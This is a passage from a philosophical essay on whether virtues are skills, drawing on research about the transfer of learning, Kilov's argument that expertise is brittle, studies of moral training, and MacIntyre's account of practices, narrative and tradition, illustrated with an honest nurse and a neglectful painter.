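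A virtue can have limits, then, but only where something relevant to it changes. Doris and Amaya say something similar about being a trustworthy source of knowledge. A person may be trustworthy only on certain subjects and in a certain community, but her trustworthiness shouldn't depend much on her mood or on whether someone has just praised her. The compassion Snow imagines has its limit in the wrong place, because a frightened man can suffer as much as a kitten. The person's reasons for the limit matter too. A trader who is honest with his countrymen but cheats foreigners, because he thinks they don't count, is loyal rather than honest. But one who is honest with all his customers may care a great deal about honesty even if he cannot bring himself to tell his father that the business is failing.

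If the nurse is truthful even when no chart would expose a lie, or when the consultant would prefer her to be vague, she probably cares that patients should not have false beliefs about their own illness. Her husband has false beliefs about his finances. If that doesn't bother her, she may value patients' rights rather than honesty. If she dislikes herself each time she changes the subject, she does respond to the value of honesty at home but fails to act on it.

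Another test is whether the trait explains and predicts conduct. Prediction alone is too easy, because very narrow traits often predict well. Anyone who has seen the man in three gales can predict how he will behave in the fourth. In Hartshorne and May's data, copying from one answer key predicted copying from a similar one far better than it predicted working after time was up. Doris thinks a fairly complete inventory of someone's local traits would tell us quite a lot about what she will do.

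Explaining the man's calm requires more. Saying that he is a person who keeps calm in that boat with those friends only repeats what everyone saw. Courage could explain his calm, but then we should also expect something new of him, such as visiting one of those friends in hospital when the others are too frightened to go. Kilov asks what good it is to call someone honest if the word neither explains why she told the truth nor gives any assurance about what she will do in other circumstances.

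Both tests are necessary, because a person can pass one and fail the other. Milgram's businessman responded to the other man's pain and still went on to the last switch, so nobody could have predicted from his compassion what he would do. A clerk who never steals because he is afraid of the cameras is very predictable. The tests don't determine how many kinds of situation a virtue must cover, and there may be no exact answer, just as there is no exact amount of Portuguese a person must know to speak it. But honesty about scan results looks too narrow, while honesty at work, with patients, colleagues and managers who want different things, may well be broad enough.

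### Answering both critics

Skill theorists face two objections. The objection from scope is that skills are too local to be virtues, and the situationist objection is that conduct is too local for people to have virtues in the traditional sense. Someone who answers the situationists by saying that virtues are local also denies the second premise of the objection from scope, that virtue is not limited to a domain. This answers the objection from scope, but it may give up much of what virtue was meant to explain.

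Annas answers the objection from scope by saying that living is a single domain. She can consistently tell the situationist that most people have learned only part of it, which makes full virtue rare. Doris replies that if it is too rare, Aristotelian ethics loses much of its appeal, because philosophers have used virtue to explain what ordinary people do and have treated it as the aim of moral education. If hardly anyone is honest, honesty can't be the reason a neighbour returned a wallet. The skill theorist can say that he is partly honest, and that this was enough for him to return it. That seems a fair answer, but partial honesty explains his conduct only in the situations it covers.

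Badhwar can also answer both, by denying that virtue has to cover a whole life. But her answer has a weakness when a decision involves more than one area of life. To decide about the extra night shifts, the nurse has to weigh the ward against her family, and the judgment she needs for that cannot belong to only one of those areas.

Local virtue may also be partly a matter of luck. Doris and Amaya ask whether people can claim credit for intellectual successes that depend on circumstances they never chose, and the same question arises about honesty. The nurse might have been evasive all day if she had worked for a firm that rewarded evasion. Nobody chooses the family that first teaches them virtue, but the nurse's honesty is more clearly her own if she would remain honest under a worse employer.

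The two answers conflict only if a philosopher gives both about the same trait. She can't answer the objection from scope by saying that honesty is part of a skill of living, which covers everything, and then answer the situationist by saying that the nurse is completely honest because the nurse is honest at work. If honesty covers everything, the nurse has only part of it. The philosopher could say instead that the nurse has all of it, but then the appeal to a skill of living was unnecessary.

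Stichter avoids this by speaking of degrees. He expects everyone to be competent in virtue and treats expertise as beyond duty, a view Alfano reports with approval. Alfano points out that this probably rules out defining a right action as what a virtuous person would do, as Rosalind Hursthouse and others want, since an expert would often do more than anyone has to. He also wonders whether a group could divide up the virtues, with one person supplying courage and another kindness. He doubts it would work, though he doesn't see how we can expect everyone to have them all. A ward might manage it for some purposes, if one nurse was good at breaking bad news and another at standing up to consultants. But if a wife hides a debt from her husband, her colleagues' honesty doesn't help him.

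The clearest loss if virtue is local is the assurance that a person will act well in unfamiliar situations. The philosopher N. J. H. Dent, whom both Doris and Kilov quote, expects a virtuous person to act well in "ever-various and novel situations". Adams's and Badhwar's accounts let us expect this only in settings the person knows. Snow's and Annas's accounts let us expect it more widely, but only if what people learn in one setting helps them in another. If the nurse's years of practicing honesty with patients don't help her to be honest at home, she will have to learn honesty again in each part of her life.

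## How far learning carries over to new settings

Psychologists call it transfer when people learn something in one setting and use it in another, and they have asked for more than a century whether people can do this. The nurse would be an example if her years of truthfulness with patients helped her tell her husband about the debt. Most of the experiments concern puzzles, memory tasks and school subjects, so they bear on her case only indirectly. But they can't be ignored by skill theorists, who claim that people learn virtues much as they learn other skills.

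### Near and far

Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to those a person has practised, and far transfer is improvement on tasks quite unlike them. A mechanic who can repair this year's engine because he knows last year's shows near transfer. Gobet and Sala write in *Cognitive training* that someone who studies algebra to get better at geometry aims at near transfer, while someone who studies it to improve their Chinese aims at far transfer. They think most cases are as easy to sort as these.

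Moral cases are harder to sort, because telling a husband about a debt is like telling a patient about a tumour in some ways and unlike it in others. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers had made little progress on far transfer because they were comparing different kinds of transfer as if they were the same. They listed nine ways cases of transfer can differ, three concerning what the learner carries over and six concerning the setting.

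| Dimension | What it asks | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is the lesson a set procedure or a general principle? | "Say the main thing first", or "people should know the truth about their own affairs" |
| Performance change | What should improve? | How well she breaks bad news, or whether she breaks it at all |
| Memory demands | Must she realise unprompted that the lesson applies? | Patients ask for their results, but her husband doesn't know there is anything to ask about |
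| Knowledge domain | How different are the subjects? | Medicine and household money |
| Physical context | How different are the places? | A ward and a kitchen |
| Temporal context | How long ago did she learn it? | Many years, with practice every day since |
| Functional context | Is the purpose the same? | Doing her job and being married |
| Social context | Who else is involved? | Colleagues nearby, and nobody |
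| Modality | Is the form of the task the same? | Talking, in both cases |

Her two conversations are similar in form but very different in purpose. Barnett and Ceci concluded that researchers had good evidence for transfer under some conditions and had not yet tested many others. They also thought it was a mistake to look for a single figure for how much far transfer people achieve.

### Words with an e and an s

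*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested whether practice at one task improves a general power such as attention or accuracy, as teachers hoped school exercises would. Five people practised marking every word containing both e and s on printed pages until they had improved considerably. Before and after this practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals.

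The trained group improved much less on these tests than on the task they had practised. Their accuracy rose most with words containing s and p, or e and r, on pages of the same style, and each of those pairs shares a letter with the pair they had practised. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between and were also somewhat faster the second time, so practice does not account for all of the trained group's gain in speed.

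Another participant practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes and cut the time for a set of pages from 617 seconds to 431 and the errors from 22 to 11. When the participant went back to marking other parts of speech, the time hardly changed and the errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth inferred that improvement in one task carries over to another only where the two share particular elements, such as the letter s or the way the eyes move along a line of a certain width. On this view the nurse might keep her habit of sitting down before she says something difficult when she is at home, but she would have no general power of honesty to use there. They admitted that their experiments were rough and warned readers not to take individual records too seriously. They also listed morality among the mental functions they had in mind, along with spelling and chess, but never tested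 it.

They noticed one gap in their method that matters for virtue. They measured only how well people did at the second task, but practice at one thing might leave a person no better at another and still help her improve at it faster. Most later researchers have also measured only performance on the second task.

### Noticing that an old lesson applies

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Of 50 students who got no help, 8 percent thought of this solution.

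Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from every side, but the mines on them will go off under any large force, so he sends small groups down different roads and they arrive together. When the experimenters mentioned that this story might help, 76 percent of the students solved the medical problem. With a less similar story, in which the general divides his army to put on a parade for a dictator, 49 percent solved it.

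In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the medical problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did. This second group remembered the general's story as well as the first, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

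When students memorised the general's story without the irrelevant ones, 43 percent solved the problem before any hint and 76 percent had solved it by the end. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem without a story, about 30 percent with one, and roughly another 50 percent after a hint. Other psychologists later found that the story did not help students who met it and the problem in different contexts, six minutes apart. Gick and Holyoak used a single medical problem throughout and warned against generalising too far from it.

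If moral learning works the same way, the nurse may already know most of what she needs. A friend could give her the hint by saying, "You tell people worse things than this every day." But the students wanted to solve the problem, while the nurse may not want to see the similarity, because then she would have to have the conversation.

### Chess, music and memory games

Chess masters and expert musicians are on average more intelligent than other people. Their lessons may not be the cause, since clever children may be more likely to take up chess and keep at it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. It found small to moderate benefits, which were smaller in higher-quality experiments.

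An experiment's quality depends largely on its comparison group. Children who get chess lessons also get attention and a reason to expect improvement. If the other children get nothing, researchers can't separate the effect of the chess from the effects of attention and expectation. An active control group helps with this by doing something else that is equally engaging.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, which are studies that average the results of many experiments. It covered 21,968 people in 332 samples, who had practised memory tasks, video games, music, chess or exercise games. Researchers measure the benefits in standard deviations, and a benefit of 0.2 means that the average person who trained did better than about 58 percent of those who did not. For far transfer, the programmes' benefits ranged from 0.04 to 0.19.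 When the team counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish successes, the benefits ranged from -0.03 to 0.02.

Sala and Gobet also found near transfer. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, they combined 41 studies of 2,375 children, who improved more on other memory tasks the more closely those tasks resembled the ones they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted this.

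Bigand and Tillmann (2022) dispute the result for music in *Near and far transfer*. They reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data and argued that the earlier analysis had left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the control groups. Their reanalysis found a significant benefit from learning music. They still accept that far transfer is rare and that few music studies are large and well controlled. The evidence on chess is also thin, because few chess studies had active control groups.

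More recent work on particular groups agrees with the general result. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* covers people with mild cognitive impairment. In five trials with 397 participants, the lasting benefit for abilities they had not practised was 0.02. In three trials, researchers also measured how well people managed everyday life just after training. The trained group did slightly worse, but there were too few people to tell whether the true difference was positive or negative. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reviews similar training for athletes and finds no supporting evidence that its benefits carry over to performance in sport.

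Barnett and Ceci might object that these averages again combine unlike things. Gobet and Sala tested whether the programmes really differ in their far-transfer effects and found almost no difference beyond what chance would produce. That is a good answer for programmes that aim to strengthen a general mental power by exercise. But the fortress story gave students a specific idea, which most of them could use on a very different problem after a hint. The meta-analyses don't address that kind of transfer, and moral teachers often hope for something like it when they tell children stories.

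### The argument from brittleness

Kilov uses research on experts against the view that virtues are skills. An expert's skill is brittle if it tends to fail when the task or setting changes. His argument runs:

1. A virtue must show itself in varied and new situations, or it can't explain how people behave across them.
2. Expert skill often fails in new situations, and sometimes makes experts worse than beginners.
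3. So either virtues don't explain conduct across situations, or they are not expert skills.

To explain what kind of flexibility virtue needs, Kilov describes the Sphex, a digging wasp that leaves its prey at the mouth of its burrow while it checks inside. In a story philosophers often repeat, if someone moves the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, however many times this happens. (Kilov notes that real wasps are less predictable.) A wasp given thousands of extra rules, one for each thing that might go wrong, would cope with a great deal but still be helpless in any situation the rules did not cover. Kilov thinks experts are like this improved wasp, with a huge stock of responses that they acquired one at a time.

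Some of his evidence shows that expertise does not carry over to other tasks. Radiologists, who look for small abnormalities in images all day, were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd. Surgeons who are good at one procedure are not necessarily good at another, even when the two are closely related. Professional baseball players could not hit the throws of Jennie Finch, an Olympic softball pitcher, although she threw at 110 kilometres an hour and they regularly hit balls at over 153. At the end of a mechanics course, 72 percent of students still could not correctly identify the forces acting on a tossed coin in mid-air, where the only force is gravity.

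Kilov also cites evidence that expertise can do harm. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained people for thousands of trials to pick out certain targets among distracting items, then swapped the targets and the distractors. People did worse than when they had first started, and needed nearly 2,500 trials to regain the level they had first reached after 1,500. That is about 67 percent more trials, not 167 percent more as Kilov writes, because 2,500 is 167 percent of 1,500. The comparison is also with their own first attempt at learning, though he describes it as one with untrained people.

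Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and found that the better players had more trouble adjusting. In a similar study, experienced accountants had more trouble than beginners applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Experienced firefighters have died running from a fire because they held on to heavy tools that their instructors had told them to drop. Survivors said that letting go of the tools felt wrong.

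Kilov offers two tentative explanations. First, practice shapes an expert's body and mind for particular surroundings, so a change of surroundings takes away something the skill relies on. Second, the mental patterns that guide experts become more specialised as they improve, like a corkscrew that opens wine better than a pocketknife but is little use for anything else. He has also wondered whether brittleness resembles overfitting, in which a machine-learning program does perfectly on the examples it learned from and badly on others. If he is right, brittleness comes with expertise, and skill theorists can't expect more practice to remove it.

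Something similar could happen with virtue. The nurse has probably learned to stay composed when patients weep. When her daughter weeps, the same composure may seem cold, and a mother with no training might comfort the girl better.

The evidence is uneven, however. Finding Waldo is not part of radiology, and the radiologists were no worse at it than anyone else. The task with swapped targets is almost entirely mechanical, so it is poor evidence about activities that require judgment. The bridge players are a better comparison, and their results give the skill theorist a little support. Experts coped fairly well when Frensch and Sternberg changed only superficial features, such as the names of the suits. Their play suffered most when the change affected the logic of the game, such as who leads the next round, but they recovered with time.

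When a nurse goes home from work, the words and relationships are different, but her main reason for telling the truth is the same. Her husband's plans depend on what he believes about their money, much as a patient's plans depend on what he believes about his illness.

### Routine and adaptive experts

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki argued in 1986 that people can become experts in two ways. Routine experts become fast and accurate at a fixed set of tasks. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them or invent new ones when the task changes.

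Hatano studied people who do long calculations in their heads by picturing an abacus. The best could remember very long strings of digits, but were no better than anyone else at remembering letters or the names of fruits. Inagaki studied kindergarten children who kept goldfish at home. When asked whether a baby frog could stay small forever, some reasoned that it could not, because their goldfish had grown. They applied what they had learned about living things from their goldfish to an animal they had never kept.

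Kilov's evidence is strongest for routine experts. Skill theorists should therefore say that virtue is like adaptive expertise. Annas in effect already does, because she holds that experts must understand their subject and be able to explain what they do. A child who has learned only that lying gets her into trouble has a routine, but one who understands that her brother will walk to a closed shop for nothing if she tells him it is open can work out for herself why a misleading shrug is also wrong.

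Kilov considers a reply close to this one, that experts at first do badly in new conditions but adapt faster than other people. He grants that this sometimes happens but says that expertise often delays adaptation, citing the studies of swapped targets, bridge players and accountants. None of these studies separated experts who understood the reasons for their methods from experts who did not.

Hatano and Inagaki also thought that people become adaptive only when their tasks vary, they can experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and the people around them value understanding. Many workplaces offer little of this. A nurse who follows a script for breaking bad news, on a ward where managers count complaints, may have become a routine expert at honesty. She might have learned more on a ward where colleagues discussed why a conversation had gone badly.

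Psychologists still disagree about how common transfer is. Some find hardly any good evidence of it, and others think it is everywhere if researchers know where to look. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted students to be able to learn for themselves after they left school. Thorndike and Woodworth left open the possibility of this kind of transfer, and it is probably the best claim for a skill theorist to make about virtue. The nurse may handle her first honest conversation about money badly, but need only five such conversations to learn what would take someone else fifty.

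### Carrying over a concern

Bashour (2021), in *How Did She Get So Good?*, objects to Stichter's account of skill as self-regulation, in which a person sets a goal and monitors her progress towards it. She argues that people acquire some skills, including moral ones, without ever aiming at them, because they were trying to develop a different skill or had no goal at all. Some of her examples are transferable skills. A girl who looks after three younger brothers because nobody else will may find, when she becomes a teacher, that she is patient with difficult children, though she never set out to be. Such cases are common enough that it would be odd to deny that moral learning ever carries over to new settings, but we can't tell from an anecdote whether the girl learned patience or was patient to begin with.

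A technique is a way of doing something, such as pausing after bad news so that the other person can take it in, while a concern is something a person cares about, such as whether other people have a true picture of their own lives. The surgeons and radiologists in Kilov's examples tried to carry over techniques. Nobody asked whether a surgeon who cared about her gallstone patients also cared about her hernia patients, presumably because everyone would expect her to.

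A concern might also prompt people in some of the ways that Gick and Holyoak's hint did. The students who had no hint did not ask themselves whether the general's story was relevant. A person who cares about honesty has a reason to ask, in any setting, whether she is misleading anyone. If concerns do prompt people in this way, they should carry over to new settings more easily than techniques, and a person who has the concern but lacks the technique will be honest but clumsy. That would make virtue different from most skills, since a chess player's concern to win doesn't help her with an unfamiliar opening. Skill theorists who include a motive in their definition of virtue, as Stichter does, can accept this difference.

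But people don't always act on their concerns in a new setting. Darley and Batson asked some seminary students to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man whom others have passed by, and asked the rest to speak about jobs. Of those assigned the parable, 53 percent helped a man they passed in a doorway, against 29 percent of the others. With so few students, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if the parable did make students more likely to help, nearly half of those due to speak on it offered the man no help.

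### Tests of moral training

Researchers have tried to train people in self-control, moral reasoning and compassion, then tested them on something they had not practised. These studies have had far fewer participants than studies of memory training, and most have not measured conduct outside the laboratory.

In studies of self-control training, participants typically spend two weeks on small acts of discipline, such as using the wrong hand to open doors, sitting up straight or not swearing, on the theory that self-control grows with exercise like a muscle. Malte Friese and colleagues combined 33 of these studies in 2017 and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations on various measures of self-control. The benefit was larger when the control group had done nothing and when the researchers included a proponent of the muscle theory. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average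 to between 0.13 and 0.24. This is more than the programmes for memory and chess achieved, but it is small and uncertain. Self-control can also serve bad ends, such as theft, so training it is at most part of training virtue.

Teachers of ethics have mostly tested how students reason. In 1985, Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies that used a questionnaire about moral dilemmas. Programmes in which students discussed dilemmas produced a gain of about 0.41, and ordinary academic courses a gain of about 0.09. Both figures measure how people rank reasons on the questionnaire, and a student's score could improve without her becoming more honest in daily life.

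Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer measured conduct. They assigned 1,143 university students to read and discuss an argument either against eating meat or about giving to charity, and obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them. Among students who discussed meat, the share of larger purchases that included it fell from 52 percent to 45 percent, while among the others it stayed at 52 percent. The students applied a lesson from the seminar room in the dining hall, where the place and purpose were different but the subject was the same. The researchers did not check whether the students also changed in other ways, such as becoming kinder to their flatmates.

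Years of studying ethics may not carry over to conduct either. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 percent of the ethics professors in their survey thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. The survey compared groups and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't establish that studying ethics has no effect. But it is a reason not to assume that people who reason well about morality will act on their reasoning.

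An eight-week meditation course made people more compassionate toward a stranger in an experiment by Paul Condon and colleagues. The 39 participants, about half of whom had taken the course, came to a laboratory, supposedly for tests of memory and attention. Each of them took the last free chair in a waiting room. An actor then came in on crutches, in obvious pain, and two other actors stayed in their seats and ignored her. Bystanders are usually less likely to help when others do nothing, but half of the meditators gave up their chairs, compared with 16 percent of those still on the waiting list for the course.

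That result would be good evidence that a concern can spread if it were typical, but a 2018 review of 22 meditation studies by Ute Kreplin and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it is. Compassion rose only in studies where one of the researchers taught the meditation, and only in comparison with people who had done nothing. Enthusiastic teachers and weak control groups had also made music and memory training look more effective than they were.

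### What each account can expect

This research threatens Annas's account the most, because her expert can apply a skill to new situations without further learning. Treating all of life as one domain would not make learning spread through it, since surgeons have to learn operations one by one even though they all belong to surgery. Annas can still hold up such an expert as an ideal, but it is harder for her to say that ordinary practice leads towards it, unless the practice is the kind that produces adaptive experts.

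The research is more encouraging for Snow and Russell, whose learner notices a gap in her own virtue and practises to close it. The radiation experiments suggest that noticing is the main obstacle and that other people can help a great deal with it. Adams's account, in which people build a virtue from modules, fits the evidence best. It predicts that learning will spread to similar situations and weaken as the situations become less similar, which is what Sala and Gobet found with children's memory. Badhwar's view that virtues go together within an area such as work is less secure. If surgeons can't carry their competence from one operation to another, she can't assume that a nurse's honesty with patients will extend to her dealings with managers.

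Aristotle could accept Kilov's conclusion, since he never thought virtue was a craft. But he did think people acquire virtues by repeating particular acts, so he also has to explain how someone who has learned to stand firm in one kind of danger comes to judge well in another. His answer is practical wisdom. Swartwood, who thinks wisdom is a skill, includes in it the ability to tell when a familiar response doesn't fit. The firefighters who kept hold of their tools lacked that ability when they needed it, and it is still unclear whether people can learn it in one field and use it in another.

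Stichter has the most reason to answer Kilov directly, and he need not accept either alternative as it stands. Kilov requires a virtuous person to cope with situations outside all her previous experience. But most people practise honesty with parents, friends, shopkeepers and teachers from childhood, and later with employers, so an adult who has learned it separately in each setting will rarely meet a wholly new one. She might be no more flexible than the improved wasp and still be honest nearly all the time. Her honesty would then explain most of her conduct, though we would have less reason to trust her if her employer asked her to do something nobody had asked of her before.

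## MacIntyre on practices, the unity of a life and tradition

Someone who has learned honesty separately at home, at school and at work has several good habits, but it isn't obvious that they add up to one virtue. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre tried to explain how they could. He begins with practices such as chess and painting, which people cannot do well without certain virtues. He then asks what those virtues contribute to a person's life as a whole, and where people get their ideas of a good life. In his view, a quality has to matter in all three ways to count as a virtue.

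MacIntyre started from particular activities because writers on virtue disagree so much about what the virtues are. Homer counts physical strength as a virtue, Benjamin Franklin's list includes cleanliness and silence, and the New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to treat as a vice. But Homer finds excellence in fighting, running a household and telling a tale, and Aristotle sometimes finds it in flute-playing or geometry. MacIntyre thought a shared idea of virtue might begin with such activities.

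### Chess for candy

MacIntyre's 1981 article *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from chapter 14 of *After Virtue*, defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own goods. As people try to meet the standards, they become more capable and revise their ideas of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, architecture, physics, and making and sustaining a family are all practices. Tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not, though a farmer may plant turnips as part of farming.

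MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child candy for playing once a week and more for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child wants only the candy, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that in time the child will come to value what chess in particular offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. A child who wants those things gains nothing by cheating, because cheating doesn't develop them.

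Candy, money, prestige and status are external goods. There are always other ways to get them, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The goods internal to chess are available only through chess or a very similar game, and only people with experience of it can judge them. When one person achieves internal goods, others often gain too. MacIntyre's example is W. G. Grace, who transformed batting and so enriched cricket for everyone who cared about it.

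MacIntyre first defines a virtue as an acquired quality that tends to enable people to achieve the goods internal to practices, and without which they cannot. He argues that every practice requires at least honesty, justice and courage, because a learner has to listen to criticism of her faults, give others the credit they deserve, and take risks.

MacIntyre denies that a practice is just a set of technical skills. Portrait painters need to know how to mix colours, but over several centuries their aims also changed. Medieval painters of saints did not ask whether the face resembled the saint's own. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters recorded a particular woman's heavy eyelids, and MacIntyre thinks Rembrandt combined the two aims. Swartwood's expert teacher, who asks what teaching is for, does what MacIntyre would expect of someone engaged in a practice. Stichter, who thinks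 the end of a skill is fixed, could reply that a practice is therefore more than a skill.

The definition supports only a rather local kind of honesty. MacIntyre admits that a great violinist may be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. He says such people rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going and deny themselves its internal goods. The first claim is plausible, since nobody could hold a tournament if every player cheated. The second is hard to believe of a master who plays fairly but cheats his sister out of her inheritance, since he seems to get everything chess has to offer.

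The nurse who is truthful with patients and evasive with her husband is in a similar position. Family life is a practice too, so she loses something at home by being evasive. MacIntyre describes a man who tells one friend the truth about how a third friend died but lies to another. Even if he lied to spare the second friend pain, he has changed their friendship. The nurse has changed her marriage in the same way, but so far MacIntyre has given no reason to think she is any less honest as a nurse.

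### A painter and his sons

MacIntyre remarks that a man may be so engrossed in his painting that he neglects his family. Suppose he paints portraits and has a wife and two young sons. He listens when older painters criticise his work and pays his assistant fairly. When he knows he has flattered a client, he scrapes off the face even though she liked it. As a painter, he is honest, just and brave. But he works every evening and most Sundays, he missed both boys' last birthdays, and his wife no longer asks when he will be home.

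The painter is failing by the standards of family life, but if he gave up his Sundays he might fail by the standards of painting, and neither set of standards determines how much time he should give to each. Aristotle's doctor had the same difficulty, because a craft has only a partial end. MacIntyre concludes that people who had only their practices to guide them would face too many conflicts and would settle them arbitrarily. As Mela (2024) explains in *Life's journeys*, MacIntyre feared that such people would be no better off than the modern people he criticises, who treat values as preferences and choose between them without reasons.

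MacIntyre has two further reasons for saying that virtues must serve a whole life. First, patience means waiting attentively without complaint, but whether it is a virtue depends on what a person is waiting for. The painter's wife could be patient with him for a year or for thirty, and to know when to stop, she needs some idea of what else her life is for. Second, we can't define integrity or constancy without referring to a whole life, since nobody can have integrity only in the studio.

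To explain what makes a life a whole, MacIntyre starts with how we understand a single action. A man digging in his garden may be preparing for winter, taking exercise or pleasing his wife, and we don't really know what he is doing until we know which of these matters to him. If he would stop once he learned that his wife didn't care about the garden, his digging belongs to the history of their marriage. MacIntyre concludes that we make sense of actions by placing them in stories, and that people live these stories before anyone tells them.

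MacIntyre argues in chapter 15, however, that people are at most co-authors of the stories they live, and sometimes less. A blog post by JAGL (2020), *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding*, reproduces the passage. Each of us is the main character in his own drama and plays a smaller part in other people's. The painter may see himself as an artist struggling to do good work, while his elder son sees him as the father who was always about to come home.

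When the painter asks what is good for him, he is asking how he could best live out his one life and bring it to completion. MacIntyre leaves the answer open and compares a life to a medieval quest. Unlike a miner looking for gold, a knight on a quest doesn't fully know what he is looking for when he starts, and he learns it partly from the dangers and temptations he meets. *MacIntyre on Personal Identity* (Mela, 2011) traces this idea to the medieval view of human beings as *in via*, or on the way. MacIntyre provisionally concludes that the good life is a life spent seeking the good life, and that the virtues include the qualities people need to keep searching and to learn from the search.

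This sounds circular, but it requires the painter to consider, for example, whether he could defend how he spent his Sundays to his sons once they are grown. He might decide to paint less, or conclude that he can't be both a good father and the painter he is capable of being. MacIntyre accepts that some such conflicts are tragic, and he criticises Aristotle for attributing them all to flawed character or bad political arrangements. Whatever the painter chooses, he may leave undone something he ought to do. Even then he can choose better or worse, and it would be better, for instance, to tell his sons truthfully why he was away.

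At this point MacIntyre adopts something very close to the objection from scope. He says the so-called virtues of a good committee man or a pool hustler are professional skills, not virtues. Someone who really has a virtue will show it in very different situations, as Hector shows the same courage in saying goodbye to his wife Andromache and in fighting Achilles.

In a postscript to the second edition, MacIntyre applies this to ruthlessness. Ruthlessness may help an explorer get his party through a wilderness alive, but it would be disastrous in a family. MacIntyre denies that it is a virtue even in the wilderness, because it doesn't contribute to a whole life in which the goods of different practices fit together. His denial doesn't extend to knowing when to be ruthless. The painter's single-mindedness fails the same test, unless he also knows when to stop painting.

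### Where the painter gets his ideas

The painter learned from other people the ideas by which he judges himself. Somebody taught him what a father owes his children, and somebody else may have taught him that great artists need not behave like other men. MacIntyre says we enter society in roles we did not choose. Children learn what a parent or a child is from stories about wicked stepmothers, lost children and sons who waste their inheritance. He thinks people can decide what to do only after asking which stories they already belong to.

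These ideas come from traditions. MacIntyre defines a living tradition as an argument that people carry on over generations, partly about the goods that make up the tradition. Medicine, for example, is a living tradition as long as doctors argue about what good medicine is. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* opens with his claim that there is "no way to possess the virtues except as part of a tradition". MacIntyre adds that virtues must also help to keep such arguments going. An argument dies out if the people in it are too timid to disagree, or too dishonest to admit that an opponent has a point.

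MacIntyre thinks people can reject the roles they inherit. The painter may reject his father's view that bringing up children is women's work. But he will need reasons, and he will probably get them from his mother, his church or the novels he has read.

### Evil practices and evil traditions

Burglars who have worked together for years might admire a neatly opened safe, train newcomers carefully, share the proceeds fairly and own up to their mistakes. If burglary is a practice, their honesty with one another is a virtue by MacIntyre's first definition. MacIntyre concedes that some practices may simply be evil. He doesn't believe torture fits his description of a practice, but he doesn't want his case to depend on that.

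MacIntyre's main reply is that his first definition of virtue is only partial, since a virtue must also serve a whole life and a tradition. He adds that a community needs laws as well as virtues. In his chapter on Aristotle, he imagines people founding a school or a hospital together, who would praise the qualities that helped the project. They would also have to prohibit acts that destroy the bonds between them, such as theft, perjury and the killing of innocent people. So he can condemn the burglary and still call the burglars brave. This fits his doubts about Aristotle's claim that nobody can have one virtue without the rest, since he thinks a brave and modest man may on occasion commit murder.

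The reply is weaker against a family that has farmed with slaves for two centuries. Farming is a practice, each heir can see his life as a single story, and the family has a tradition, with sermons and disputes about how a good master behaves. They seem to meet all of MacIntyre's conditions. He could say that their tradition would not survive an argument in which the slaves took part. That is probably true, but the family will want to know why they should listen to slaves.

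Mela thinks the problem of vicious practices was one reason MacIntyre turned to Thomism, the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. In *After Virtue* he rejected what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology" and tried to explain the human good in terms of practices, lives and traditions alone. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he called this a mistake. Human beings, like dolphins, can do well or badly as the kind of animal they are. They begin life helpless, fall ill, and often need care again when they are old. They learn to reason for themselves only if other people look after them without calculating what they will get in return. So he gave a central place to virtues of giving and receiving, such as generosity in response to another person's need.

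This gives him an answer to the slave-owners, who live off other people's work and deny those people what every human being needs. It also changes the painter's case. He could become a painter only because somebody once did for him what he is failing to do for his sons, so they are not just another commitment that competes with painting.

### Living without a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to in order to live well. Strawson describes himself as "Episodic". He knows that he is the same human being who was once a child, but he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. He doesn't think his life is any worse for this. He also warns that the more people retell their lives, the more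 they risk getting them wrong.

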